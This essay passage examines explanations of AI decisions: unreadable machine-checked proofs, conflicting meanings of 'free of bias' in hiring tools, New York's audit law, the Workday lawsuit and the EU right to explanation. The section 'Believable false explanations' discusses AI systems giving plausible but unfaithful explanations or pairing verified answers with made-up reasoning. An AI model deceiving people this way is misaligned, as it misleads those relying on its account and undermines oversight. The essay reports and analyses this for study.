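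### Proofs that nobody yet understands

In mathematics, people want a proof as the explanation, and AI now produces proofs that mathematicians can't follow. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. He did not release a paper explaining it.

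People can check a Lean proof without understanding it, because a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Having several versions is a sensible precaution. Two months before that article, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that let Lean accept an invalid proof of the theorem.

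Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions to answer when checking Alpöge's proof: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in the kernel. Only the first question requires mathematical understanding, and only of the statement, a tiny part of the 17 million lines. Within a day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt agreed that it was very likely correct but added that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Alpöge himself admits in Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that he does not understand all of its arguments.

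The proof's length is weak evidence that people will never understand it. Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later said he was joking, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The real figure is about 60,000 pages, which would still take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day, but he bets that most of it is unnecessary. Lean code can also be very long even when specialists know the underlying argument well. When Anthropic had Claude translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, the result was 13 million lines by Trail of Bits' count, though specialists have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s.

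"People can't understand it" may therefore mean that only experts do, that nobody does yet, or that nobody ever could. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fits the first meaning, and the Riemann proof fits the second for now. The third is hard to establish by example, because someone may later find a simpler argument, though finding one can take a long time. In 1976, computers worked through a huge number of cases to help prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. In HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that a conceptually clear explanation is still missing.

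Explanations are sometimes hard to follow because they are badly written. In September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians accepted it because its Lean version passed the check, but those interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not separate the important parts from the routine ones, though he thinks it could be useful after "some serious re-writing". Proofs written by people can be just as hard to follow. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023) describes Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of another conjecture in 2012, more than 500 pages that almost no mathematicians could make sense of.

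Checking a proof can also help people simplify it before they understand it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, so a team led by Johan Commelin translated the proof into Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares such work to a project in which one mathematician designs the structure and people around the world fill in the holes.

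### From a machine's algorithm to a readable paper

Two other problems show how quickly experts can understand a machine's discovery. One, called 3SUM, is to determine whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The other is to find the shortest route between every pair of *n* points in a network. Textbook methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, and many researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. An internal Claude model did so while working on a question about cryptography, in a session with no human input.

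Anthropic showed the algorithm to two specialists in September 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented a simpler, stronger version the following month, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent would reduce the work by less than 2%, and the algorithm has enormous hidden overhead. The result matters because it refuted two assumptions on which researchers had built a large body of theory.

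Both problems reduce to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers and calculating only some entries of the result. One could calculate each wanted entry separately, or use a known fast method that calculates every entry. The new algorithm follows a fast method from 1982 but skips every branch that doesn't contribute to a wanted entry. Many wanted entries share the same intermediate products, so this takes fewer steps than either alternative. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed, so few people were better prepared to see why this one worked.

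They then made the algorithm easier for others to follow by explaining its central part without the field's specialist language and replacing one of Claude's steps with known results. With Claude, they had also found versions with slightly better exponents, but they left these out because they were much more complicated. Nine days after the first paper, Karingula and Lovett (2026) accepted weaker exponents to get an even simpler proof in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. At each stage of their method, every wanted entry is the sum of six shared products minus one product specific to that entry.

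There is good evidence that Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood the algorithm, because they adapted it to answer questions that arrive one at a time and used that version to refute three further conjectures in some cases. They finished the paper before Lean confirmed their main results, so they did not need the check to understand the argument. They did have help from AI, using Claude to check details and improve the writing, and Karingula and Lovett worked with a large group of AI agents that looked for simplifications. A more capable machine may therefore also be a better teacher, as the physicist Adam Brown hopes in HeadTopics' report. But this algorithm rests on an idea that fits into a few pages, and nobody knows whether the Riemann proof does too.

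### Believable false explanations

Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tell people "highly believable lies", tailored to what each person can understand. He argues that such a system would be able to lie this way, but he doesn't show that it would have a reason to. A system can mislead people even without such a reason, and today's language models already give plausible explanations that omit what changed their decisions. Similarly, in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao says that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly, whereas AI-generated mathematical arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

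Lean protects people well against a false theorem, since persuasive prose has no effect on its kernel, but it does not protect them against a false account of why the theorem is true. After OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows that the two arguments differ. At one step, OpenAI's paper relies on an earlier publication that the code does not use. Hansen thinks that the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

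Nobody has suggested that this mismatch was deliberate. But for four weeks, anyone who trusted the paper's argument because the code had passed was relying on a check of something else. A dishonest system could exploit the same gap by giving a correct, verified answer with a made-up explanation of how it got there.

### Credit and hiring models

Little of this applies directly to the models that score borrowers and job applicants today. Secrecy and size are enough to make those models opaque, and nobody has shown that credit models contain ideas people couldn't understand.

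A very large network such as Nubank's may have learned patterns in customers' transactions that bankers have no name for. Analysts could look for them as Schut and colleagues did in chess, by finding directions in the network's internal numbers and studying customers who illustrate them. But analysts would find it harder than chess players do to check whether what they learned is true. Chess players can test an idea in a game the same afternoon, whereas a lender may wait years to see whether borrowers repay, and never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

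Machine-checked proof could help with some narrow questions. Engineers might prove that a credit program never lowers a score when income rises and everything else stays the same. They could not prove that a particular refusal was right, because no axioms determine who should get a loan. Confirming that the formal statement matches what people mean was the easy part of checking the Riemann proof, but it would be the hardest part in lending and hiring, because people disagree about what a good decision is.

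The possibility most relevant to an applicant is that only experts can understand the explanation. The people who learned from AlphaZero were among the world's best chess players, and those who made sense of Claude's algorithm had spent years on the same problems. A lender's engineers might understand their model just as well, but that alone would not help the woman whose application it rejected.

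## What "free of bias" means and how a system could show it

The engineers' understanding also would not settle whether the lender had discriminated against her. "Free of bias" can mean several things, some of them incompatible. Hiring is a good example because American employment law has compared selection rates between groups for decades, and New York City now makes some employers publish their rates.

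### Four meanings of the phrase

In its simplest sense, "free of bias" means that a system ignores protected traits such as race, sex, age and disability. Workday uses the phrase this way. It told ITPro that its technology "looks only at job qualifications".

The other common meanings concern results. Some people want equal selection rates, so that a tool recommends the same share of each group. Others want equal error rates, so that it overlooks capable people and recommends unsuitable ones at the same rates in each group. Still others want a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. If 80% of the men a tool recommends could do the job well, then so could 80% of the women it recommends. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) also describes a standard for individuals, that similar people should get similar results. To apply that standard,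 someone has to decide which differences between applicants matter.

An invented employer receives applications from two groups, the Blues and the Greens, and uses a tool to choose whom to interview.

| | Blues | Greens |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Could do the job well | 500 | 200 |
| Could do it and got an interview | 300 | 120 |
| Could not do it and got an interview | 75 | 30 |

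The tool picks 37.5% of the Blues for interviews and 15% of the Greens. Its recommendations are equally accurate for both groups, since 80% of those it picks could do the job (300 of 375 Blues and 120 of 150 Greens). It also picks 60% of the capable people in each group. But among those who could not do the job, it picks 15% of the Blues and only 3.75% of the Greens.

The employer could truthfully say the tool is equally reliable for both groups, and a Green could reply, just as truthfully, that an unsuitable Blue is four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable Green. The table doesn't show whether the tool took anyone's group into account.

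### Why the measures conflict

Algebra shows that better engineering would not resolve this disagreement. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that could do the job. The true-positive rate is the share of the group's capable people whom the tool picks, and the false-positive rate is the share of its unsuitable people whom the tool picks. Precision is the share of the tool's picks who are capable.

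In a group of *N* applicants, the tool picks *p* × *N* × (true-positive rate) capable people. For each of them it also picks (1 − precision)/precision unsuitable people. Dividing the number of unsuitable picks by the (1 − *p*) × *N* unsuitable applicants gives

false-positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × true-positive rate

For the Blues this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%. For the Greens it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 3.75%. If precision and the true-positive rate are the same for both groups, only *p* can differ, so unequal base rates produce unequal false-positive rates. To raise the Greens' rate to 15%, the employer would have to interview 120 unsuitable Greens instead of 30, and then only half of the Greens it interviewed could do the job.

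Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, in a study of court risk scores like COMPAS. A false positive in court is much worse than an undeserved interview, because the court may treat a harmless person as dangerous.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan found a similar conflict for scores that state a probability. Suppose the scores are calibrated, which means that among people with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out to be capable, in both groups. Suppose also that capable people average a score of *a* in both groups, and unsuitable people average *b*. Each group's overall average must then equal its base rate:

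*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* = *p*

This rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *b*/(1 − *a*). Since *a* and *b* are the same for both groups, *p* must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect tool, which gives every capable person a 1 and everyone else a 0. That tool would still select 50% of the Blues and 20% of the Greens, so it would not equalise selection rates.

The conflict can be small. With base rates of 50% and 48%, and the same precision and true-positive rate as before, the false-positive rates would be 15% and 13.8%. An employer whose groups differ that little cannot use the conflict to justify a large gap in error rates.

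The proofs also take the base rates as given, but an employer seldom knows them because it learns how well people work only if it hires them. Dayforce's tool learns from the candidates whom recruiters moved forward, so if recruiters had overlooked half of the capable Greens, a true base rate of 40% would appear in the records as 20%. A tool could then match the records equally well for both groups and still repeat the recruiters' mistake.

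### Leaving the trait out

A common response is to delete the protected trait from the data. This often fails because other features are proxies that carry some of the same information. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) gives graduation year, zip code and continuous employment as examples. Suppose 10% of the men and 40% of the women who apply for a job have a gap in their employment history, and a tool recommends every applicant without a gap. It will recommend 90% of the men and 60% of the women, even though its data doesn't include sex.

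Several weak proxies can add up to a strong one. Suppose three facts about an applicant are each twice as likely to be true of women as of men, and are otherwise unrelated. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the probability that an applicant with all three is a woman is 89%, since the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 to 1. A network with thousands of features can combine far more weak proxies than this, even if nobody intended it to.

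Illinois has prohibited employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A model may still recover much of the same information from the school an applicant attended or the length of her commute. Deleting all data related to a protected trait would be more thorough, but it would also delete real qualifications. Years of experience, for example, are related to age, but many jobs require them.

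Bias can also come from the outcome that a model learns to predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines a company that defines a good employee as someone who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, a model trained on that definition will disadvantage them, even if they are better at everything else. He also describes a British medical school that built a selection program in the 1980s from its old admissions decisions. The program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

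In the best-known case, from 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Without using race, it predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Among the patients the algorithm selected automatically, correcting this would have raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%.

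Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs on average, but they were not equally ill. So even after choosing one of the four definitions, the hospital still had to decide what the score should measure. When the researchers and the manufacturer retrained the algorithm to predict a mixture of cost and health, the gap in illness shrank by 84%.

They could find the problem only because they had records of race. An employer that never collects such data cannot calculate selection rates by race, and people may mistake the lack of evidence of bias for fairness.

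### Does a lack of bias need an explanation to prove it?

Yampolskiy lists proving that a system is free of bias among the main reasons for wanting explanations. One could argue more strongly that only an explanation can prove this, because discriminating means deciding for a forbidden reason, and only an explanation can reveal the reasons behind a decision.

American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating someone worse because of a protected trait) from disparate impact (using a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage). People can find disparate impact by comparing outcomes across groups. Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with health records without needing to know why any particular patient received a particular score. But to fix the problem, they had to know that the algorithm predicted cost.

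Comparing outcomes between groups can miss disparate treatment. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. The lender approves both, but its model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this difference, which could matter if the applicants' debts rose.

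An explanation might expose such a model or hide it. A dishonest lender can design a model so that SHAP gives a misleading explanation of it, and Arcuschin and colleagues found that language models' explanations leave out factors that change their hiring decisions. Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that post-hoc explanations are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model treats groups alike, because equal treatment depends on what would happen if someone's group changed, and data about real people cannot show that without assumptions about cause and effect. This is a strong argument against a certificate based only on an explanation. It is less of a problem for an auditor who can submit altered applications and see how the model's decisions change, although changing the name on a resume does not recreate the career that a person of another race or sex would have had.

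Even a completely readable model would not show whether a system is free of bias. SCHUFA's table shows how many points applicants lose for a recent move. If recent immigrants have moved more often than other people, they will lose more points, but the table doesn't show how many more, because that depends on the population. Someone would have to compare the scores of actual immigrants with those of other people, and then judge whether the difference was justified.

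Tests cannot prove that a system is free of bias. If an auditor switches the names on 1,000 randomly chosen applications and no decision changes, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three decisions in 1,000 depend on the name. An employer with a million applicants might still reject up to 3,000 of them because of their names. The test also doesn't check for proxies such as employment gaps.

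Neither an explanation nor a test can therefore show that a system has no bias of any kind. A company can show only that a stated measure stayed within a stated limit for stated groups over a stated period. A regulator could check such a claim and see from it what the company had not examined.

### Impact ratios and New York's law

The measure employers know best is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 60% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 30/60, or 0.5. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The agency calls this four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*, and it is not the legal test for discrimination.

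New York City made the ratio part of its law on automated hiring, which took effect in July 2023. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its rules, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has calculated the ratios within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor must compare the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

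The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though the figure might help someone who sues under another law. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability, which are among the main grounds of the case against Workday.

An example in the city's rules shows why combined groups matter. Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.98 and Native Americans 0.85, but Native American women have 0.79, just below four-fifths. However, there are only 17 Native American women, seven of whom were successful, and one more success would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The ratio for women as a whole is much more certain and, allowing for chance, probably lies between 0.90 and 1.06. The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids drawing conclusions from very small numbers, but it also means that nobody has to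 publish figures for the smallest groups.

Missing data are a bigger weakness. The same example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but it would drop below 0.8 if 22 of those 250 people were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected.

Pooling can also hide disparities. The law allows several employers to rely on one audit of a shared tool. If one employer advances 60% of men and 30% of women, and another of the same size advances 30% of men and 60% of women, their combined ratio is 1.0, although each has a ratio of 0.5.

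For tools that produce a score, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, the middle score of all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this method cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women might score above the median while men take all of the top 20 places. The official ratio would be 1.0, but an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would interview no women.

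### How much the law has revealed

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the first six months. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, though more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report, and such software often includes some automation.

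The other companies may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can conclude that the law doesn't apply. Employers make that judgment themselves, so outsiders can't tell a company that broke the law from one that didn't need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" in a study that Gerchick and colleagues describe.

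In the 13 audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. That is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer with a bad result has good reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law does not cover it. Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing demographic data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results and made it harder to see whether a tool had changed.

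The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city received only two complaints in two years, and only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to its complaint line reached the right place.

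There may have been only two complaints because applicants often don't know that an employer has used AI to screen them, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. People won't report a tool they don't know about, so an agency that waits for reports will hear about very few violations.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In October 2026 the agency proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. The article mentions no penalty under the hiring law, so it is too early to say whether the extra staff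 will change how employers behave.

### Mobley v. Workday

In his lawsuit against Workday, Derek Mobley asks a court to judge a hiring tool by its effects. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but in July 2024 she let the case proceed, partly on the theory that Workday may have acted as an "agent" of the employers, as Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* recounts. The remaining claim is mainly one of disparate impact. Workday answers that its software ignores race and age, which is a different meaning of "free of bias" from the one in the lawsuit. Both sides could be right if the tools ignore age but prefer features that are rarer among older candidates.

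In June 2026 Lin also let proceed the claim that the software screens people out through proxies such as gaps in employment, which can reflect illness or disability. She allowed claims under California law from people who had applied for jobs outside the state. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), she did so because the applicants allege that Workday's operations in California produced the scores and rejections. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate.

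The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue together. On September 15 they asked for class status, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex (Hoff, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, 2026). Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Judge Lin to break up the separate age-discrimination group. If she agrees, the group's members could still sue individually (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

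The filings show how hard it is to prove such a claim. Bot Mutiny reports that the case concerns three features: one that compares resumes with job postings, one that rates applications and one that finds past applicants for new openings. Each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday points out that the applicants' own expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained did not include it.

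Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a long list of rejections weaker evidence that a tool is biased. But most applications fail wherever people send them, so the comparison barely tests whether the tools make failure more likely for older people. A better test would compare older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, at employers with the features and at employers without them. That requires applicants' ages, or a reliable way to estimate them, and a record of which applications the software scored.

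### Who must prove what

In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, applicants must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for its business. Even if the employer proves this, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less discriminatory effects.

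| Claim | What the challenger must show | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, disparate treatment | The employer treated someone worse because of a protected trait | It must state a lawful reason, but need not prove it |
| Title VII, disparate impact | A particular practice causes a disparity | The practice is job-related and necessary for the business |
| Federal age law, disparate impact | A particular practice harms older workers disproportionately | It relied on a reasonable factor other than age |
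| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer used a covered tool without a current audit or the required notices | It met those duties; the size of the gap doesn't matter |

Opacity affects the first step most, because applicants may not know which part of a hiring process rejected them. Under Title VII, a court may treat the whole process as one practice if they can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. That could help an applicant challenging a network whose features interact in thousands of ways, but not if she cannot show that the network ever scored her, which is the weakness Workday alleges.

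At the second step, the employer must show that the score is job-related, even if the system is opaque. A study showing that people with high scores did the job better might prove this, but a printout of feature weights would not. A vendor whose tool had only learned to imitate recruiters would still need evidence about job performance.

Federal agencies have become less willing to bring such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and the EEOC removed its guidance on AI and discrimination that year. Title VII and the laws on age and disability still apply to automated decisions, as Legal 500 noted in November 2026, but enforcement now depends more on private lawsuits like Mobley's. There have been few of these. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* attribute this partly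 to applicants not knowing that employers use AI.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess their systems every year and report any discrimination to the state's Attorney General. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that focuses on notices, data correction and human review. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes the new law as dropping all three duties.

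One federal objection to Colorado's old law was that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects. The algebra partly supports this objection, since an employer cannot equalise selection rates between groups whose base rates truly differ without accepting more mistakes. But the law required reasonable care, which an employer could have taken by looking for bad proxies and badly chosen targets. Fixing a fault like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found makes a score both fairer and a more accurate measure of need.

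The replacement law does not make companies prove that their tools are unbiased. It confirms that both the developer and the user of a tool can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination law, each in proportion to its fault, and it cancels contract terms that would shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to someone else. However, a company that refuses a human review because it would be commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

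An October draft of the state's rules also presumed that a tool's score had influenced a decision if someone saw the score and then made a matching decision, unless the employer could show otherwise, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains. An applicant would then not have to prove what a recruiter was thinking.

Colorado adopted its final rules on November 19, and companies must comply with the law from January 1, 2027. It is unclear when the state will be able to enforce it. The AI company xAI sued in April to challenge the original law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. Under a court order, the Attorney General cannot act on violations until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that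 request and may decide not to. People can sue for discrimination without waiting for that ruling, and from January, job applicants in Colorado should at least receive notice that a tool will help decide whether they are hired.

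## The reasons owed to a person who is refused

Some laws give people a right to reasons after a decision, because a notice that a company uses a scoring tool does not help an applicant find out why it turned her down. The rules on credit are among the most developed. An applicant may want to understand the refusal, challenge it, or do better next time, and a letter may serve only some of these purposes. The woman with 640 SCHUFA points can understand her refusal from her total and the pass mark. To challenge it, she needs the facts SCHUFA recorded about her, and to plan her next attempt, she needs to know how many points she lost for her card applications.

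### Why there might be a right to reasons

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a moral case for such a right. She adopts the view that people have a right when they have an interest important enough to justify placing duties on others. Here that interest is what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent your interests and values to those who make decisions about you, and to further them within an institution. It matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people can't easily leave. Credit is a fair example, since going to another lender is pointless if that lender uses the same score.

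Opacity threatens this interest because people who don't know a rule can't adapt or object to it. Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people both causal explanations of their rules, which state which facts lead to which outcomes, and normative ones, which state why the institution considers the rule justified. SCHUFA's table is a causal explanation, and the bureau's statistical reason for penalising recent moves is the beginning of a normative one. Finally, Vredenburgh argues that the burden of providing such explanations is tolerable.

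One objection is that most people would do better with a capable advocate than with an explanation. Patients rely on doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, and a borrower could similarly rely on an ombudsman or a consumer organisation. People have repeatedly misread explanations in experiments, so a lender might spend money on letters that don't help people defend themselves. And if a lender had to adopt a less accurate model to explain its decisions, some people would lose loans so that others could be given reasons.

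This objection is stronger against a duty to make everyone understand the whole model than against a duty to state the facts and the rule behind one refusal. An advocate needs those reasons too, and sometimes only the person affected can see that a fact is wrong, as when Alain Vizcay Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The loss of accuracy seems small for ordinary credit tables, though it could be larger for a network like Nubank's.

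### A contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from adding to what it had already sent, which was a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna refused her request to enforce it. The city considered that the company had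 done its duty, although the company had sent her nothing new.

CK sued again, and the Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that the company's account was false. The score it had sent her showed very good credit, yet she had been refused on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert proposed that the company give her the data it had used about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which people received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see the scores that the same formula had produced for other people in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

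Even a few of these figures could expose a false explanation. Suppose a company says that it weighted four factors equally, and that an applicant's values were 70, 80, 80 and 90. Her score should be 80, and no weighted average of those values can be below 70. If the lender received a score of 20, the company must have calculated it some other way.

### What the company has to describe

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much CK could demand under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the GDPR explicitly mentions explanations only in a recital, part of the introduction that guides interpretation. Article 15, which is binding, entitles people to "meaningful information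 about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU compared translations of the word "meaningful" in Article 15. The Dutch version suggests that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the Spanish that it should be significant. The German and English versions can also suggest that people should be able to understand it. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It also reasoned that the information should help a person exercise her rights to give her point of view on an automated decision and to contest it, and she can't do either properly without understanding the reasons. The court concluded that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced.

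The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible letter about something the model never used would break the law. The company must also explain how it reached the result behind the refusal, because that result differed from the one it stated.

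The CJEU held that neither a complex formula on its own, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It added that complexity does not relieve a company of the duty to explain. A lender therefore can't defend itself by saying that it cannot find out how its own network treated an applicant, though the court did not say whether such a lender must stop using the network.

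The court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. But the judges did not guarantee that giving one would be enough to comply, and they did not discuss how quickly advice based on it can go out of date.

The court confirmed that CK can see her personal data and check that they are correct, but it left unclear whether she can check the explanation herself. It did not include the expert's list of other people's scores in the minimum she must receive. If that list contains protected data, an authority or court must decide how much of it she may see.

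### Who may see a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse to explain its method just by declaring it secret. When a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that particular case and decides whether the applicant may see all, some or none of the material. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because a country can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

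Like the closed review of security systems, this arrangement lets an outsider check the company's account in private. For example, an official with the other scores could check whether equal weighting would have produced them. The arrangement works only if authorities have the staff and skill to check and applicants have the patience to ask. CK's first ruling became final after October 2019, the CJEU's answer came in February 2025, and the Vienna court then still had to apply it.

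Earlier national rulings were more favourable to companies. According to Górski, courts generally accepted a description of the kinds of data, the main factors, the purpose of the model and the role of automation, and did not require enough detail for a person to recalculate her score. An Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian federal court required only the overall weight a system gives each factor. Those weights can mislead an individual. In Górski's example, a model gives income half the weight in general, but credit history decides a particular case. After the CJEU's judgment, overall weights alone look insufficient because the person is entitled to an explanation of her own result.

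### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR right applies mainly to decisions made "solely" by automated means, so companies may try to pass responsibility to one another, which could leave the applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation. A credit bureau may argue that it only calculates a score and that the lender makes the decision. The lender may answer that it doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

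In December 2023, the CJEU held in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that this judgment left open how much information the person should get, a question the court later answered in CK's case.

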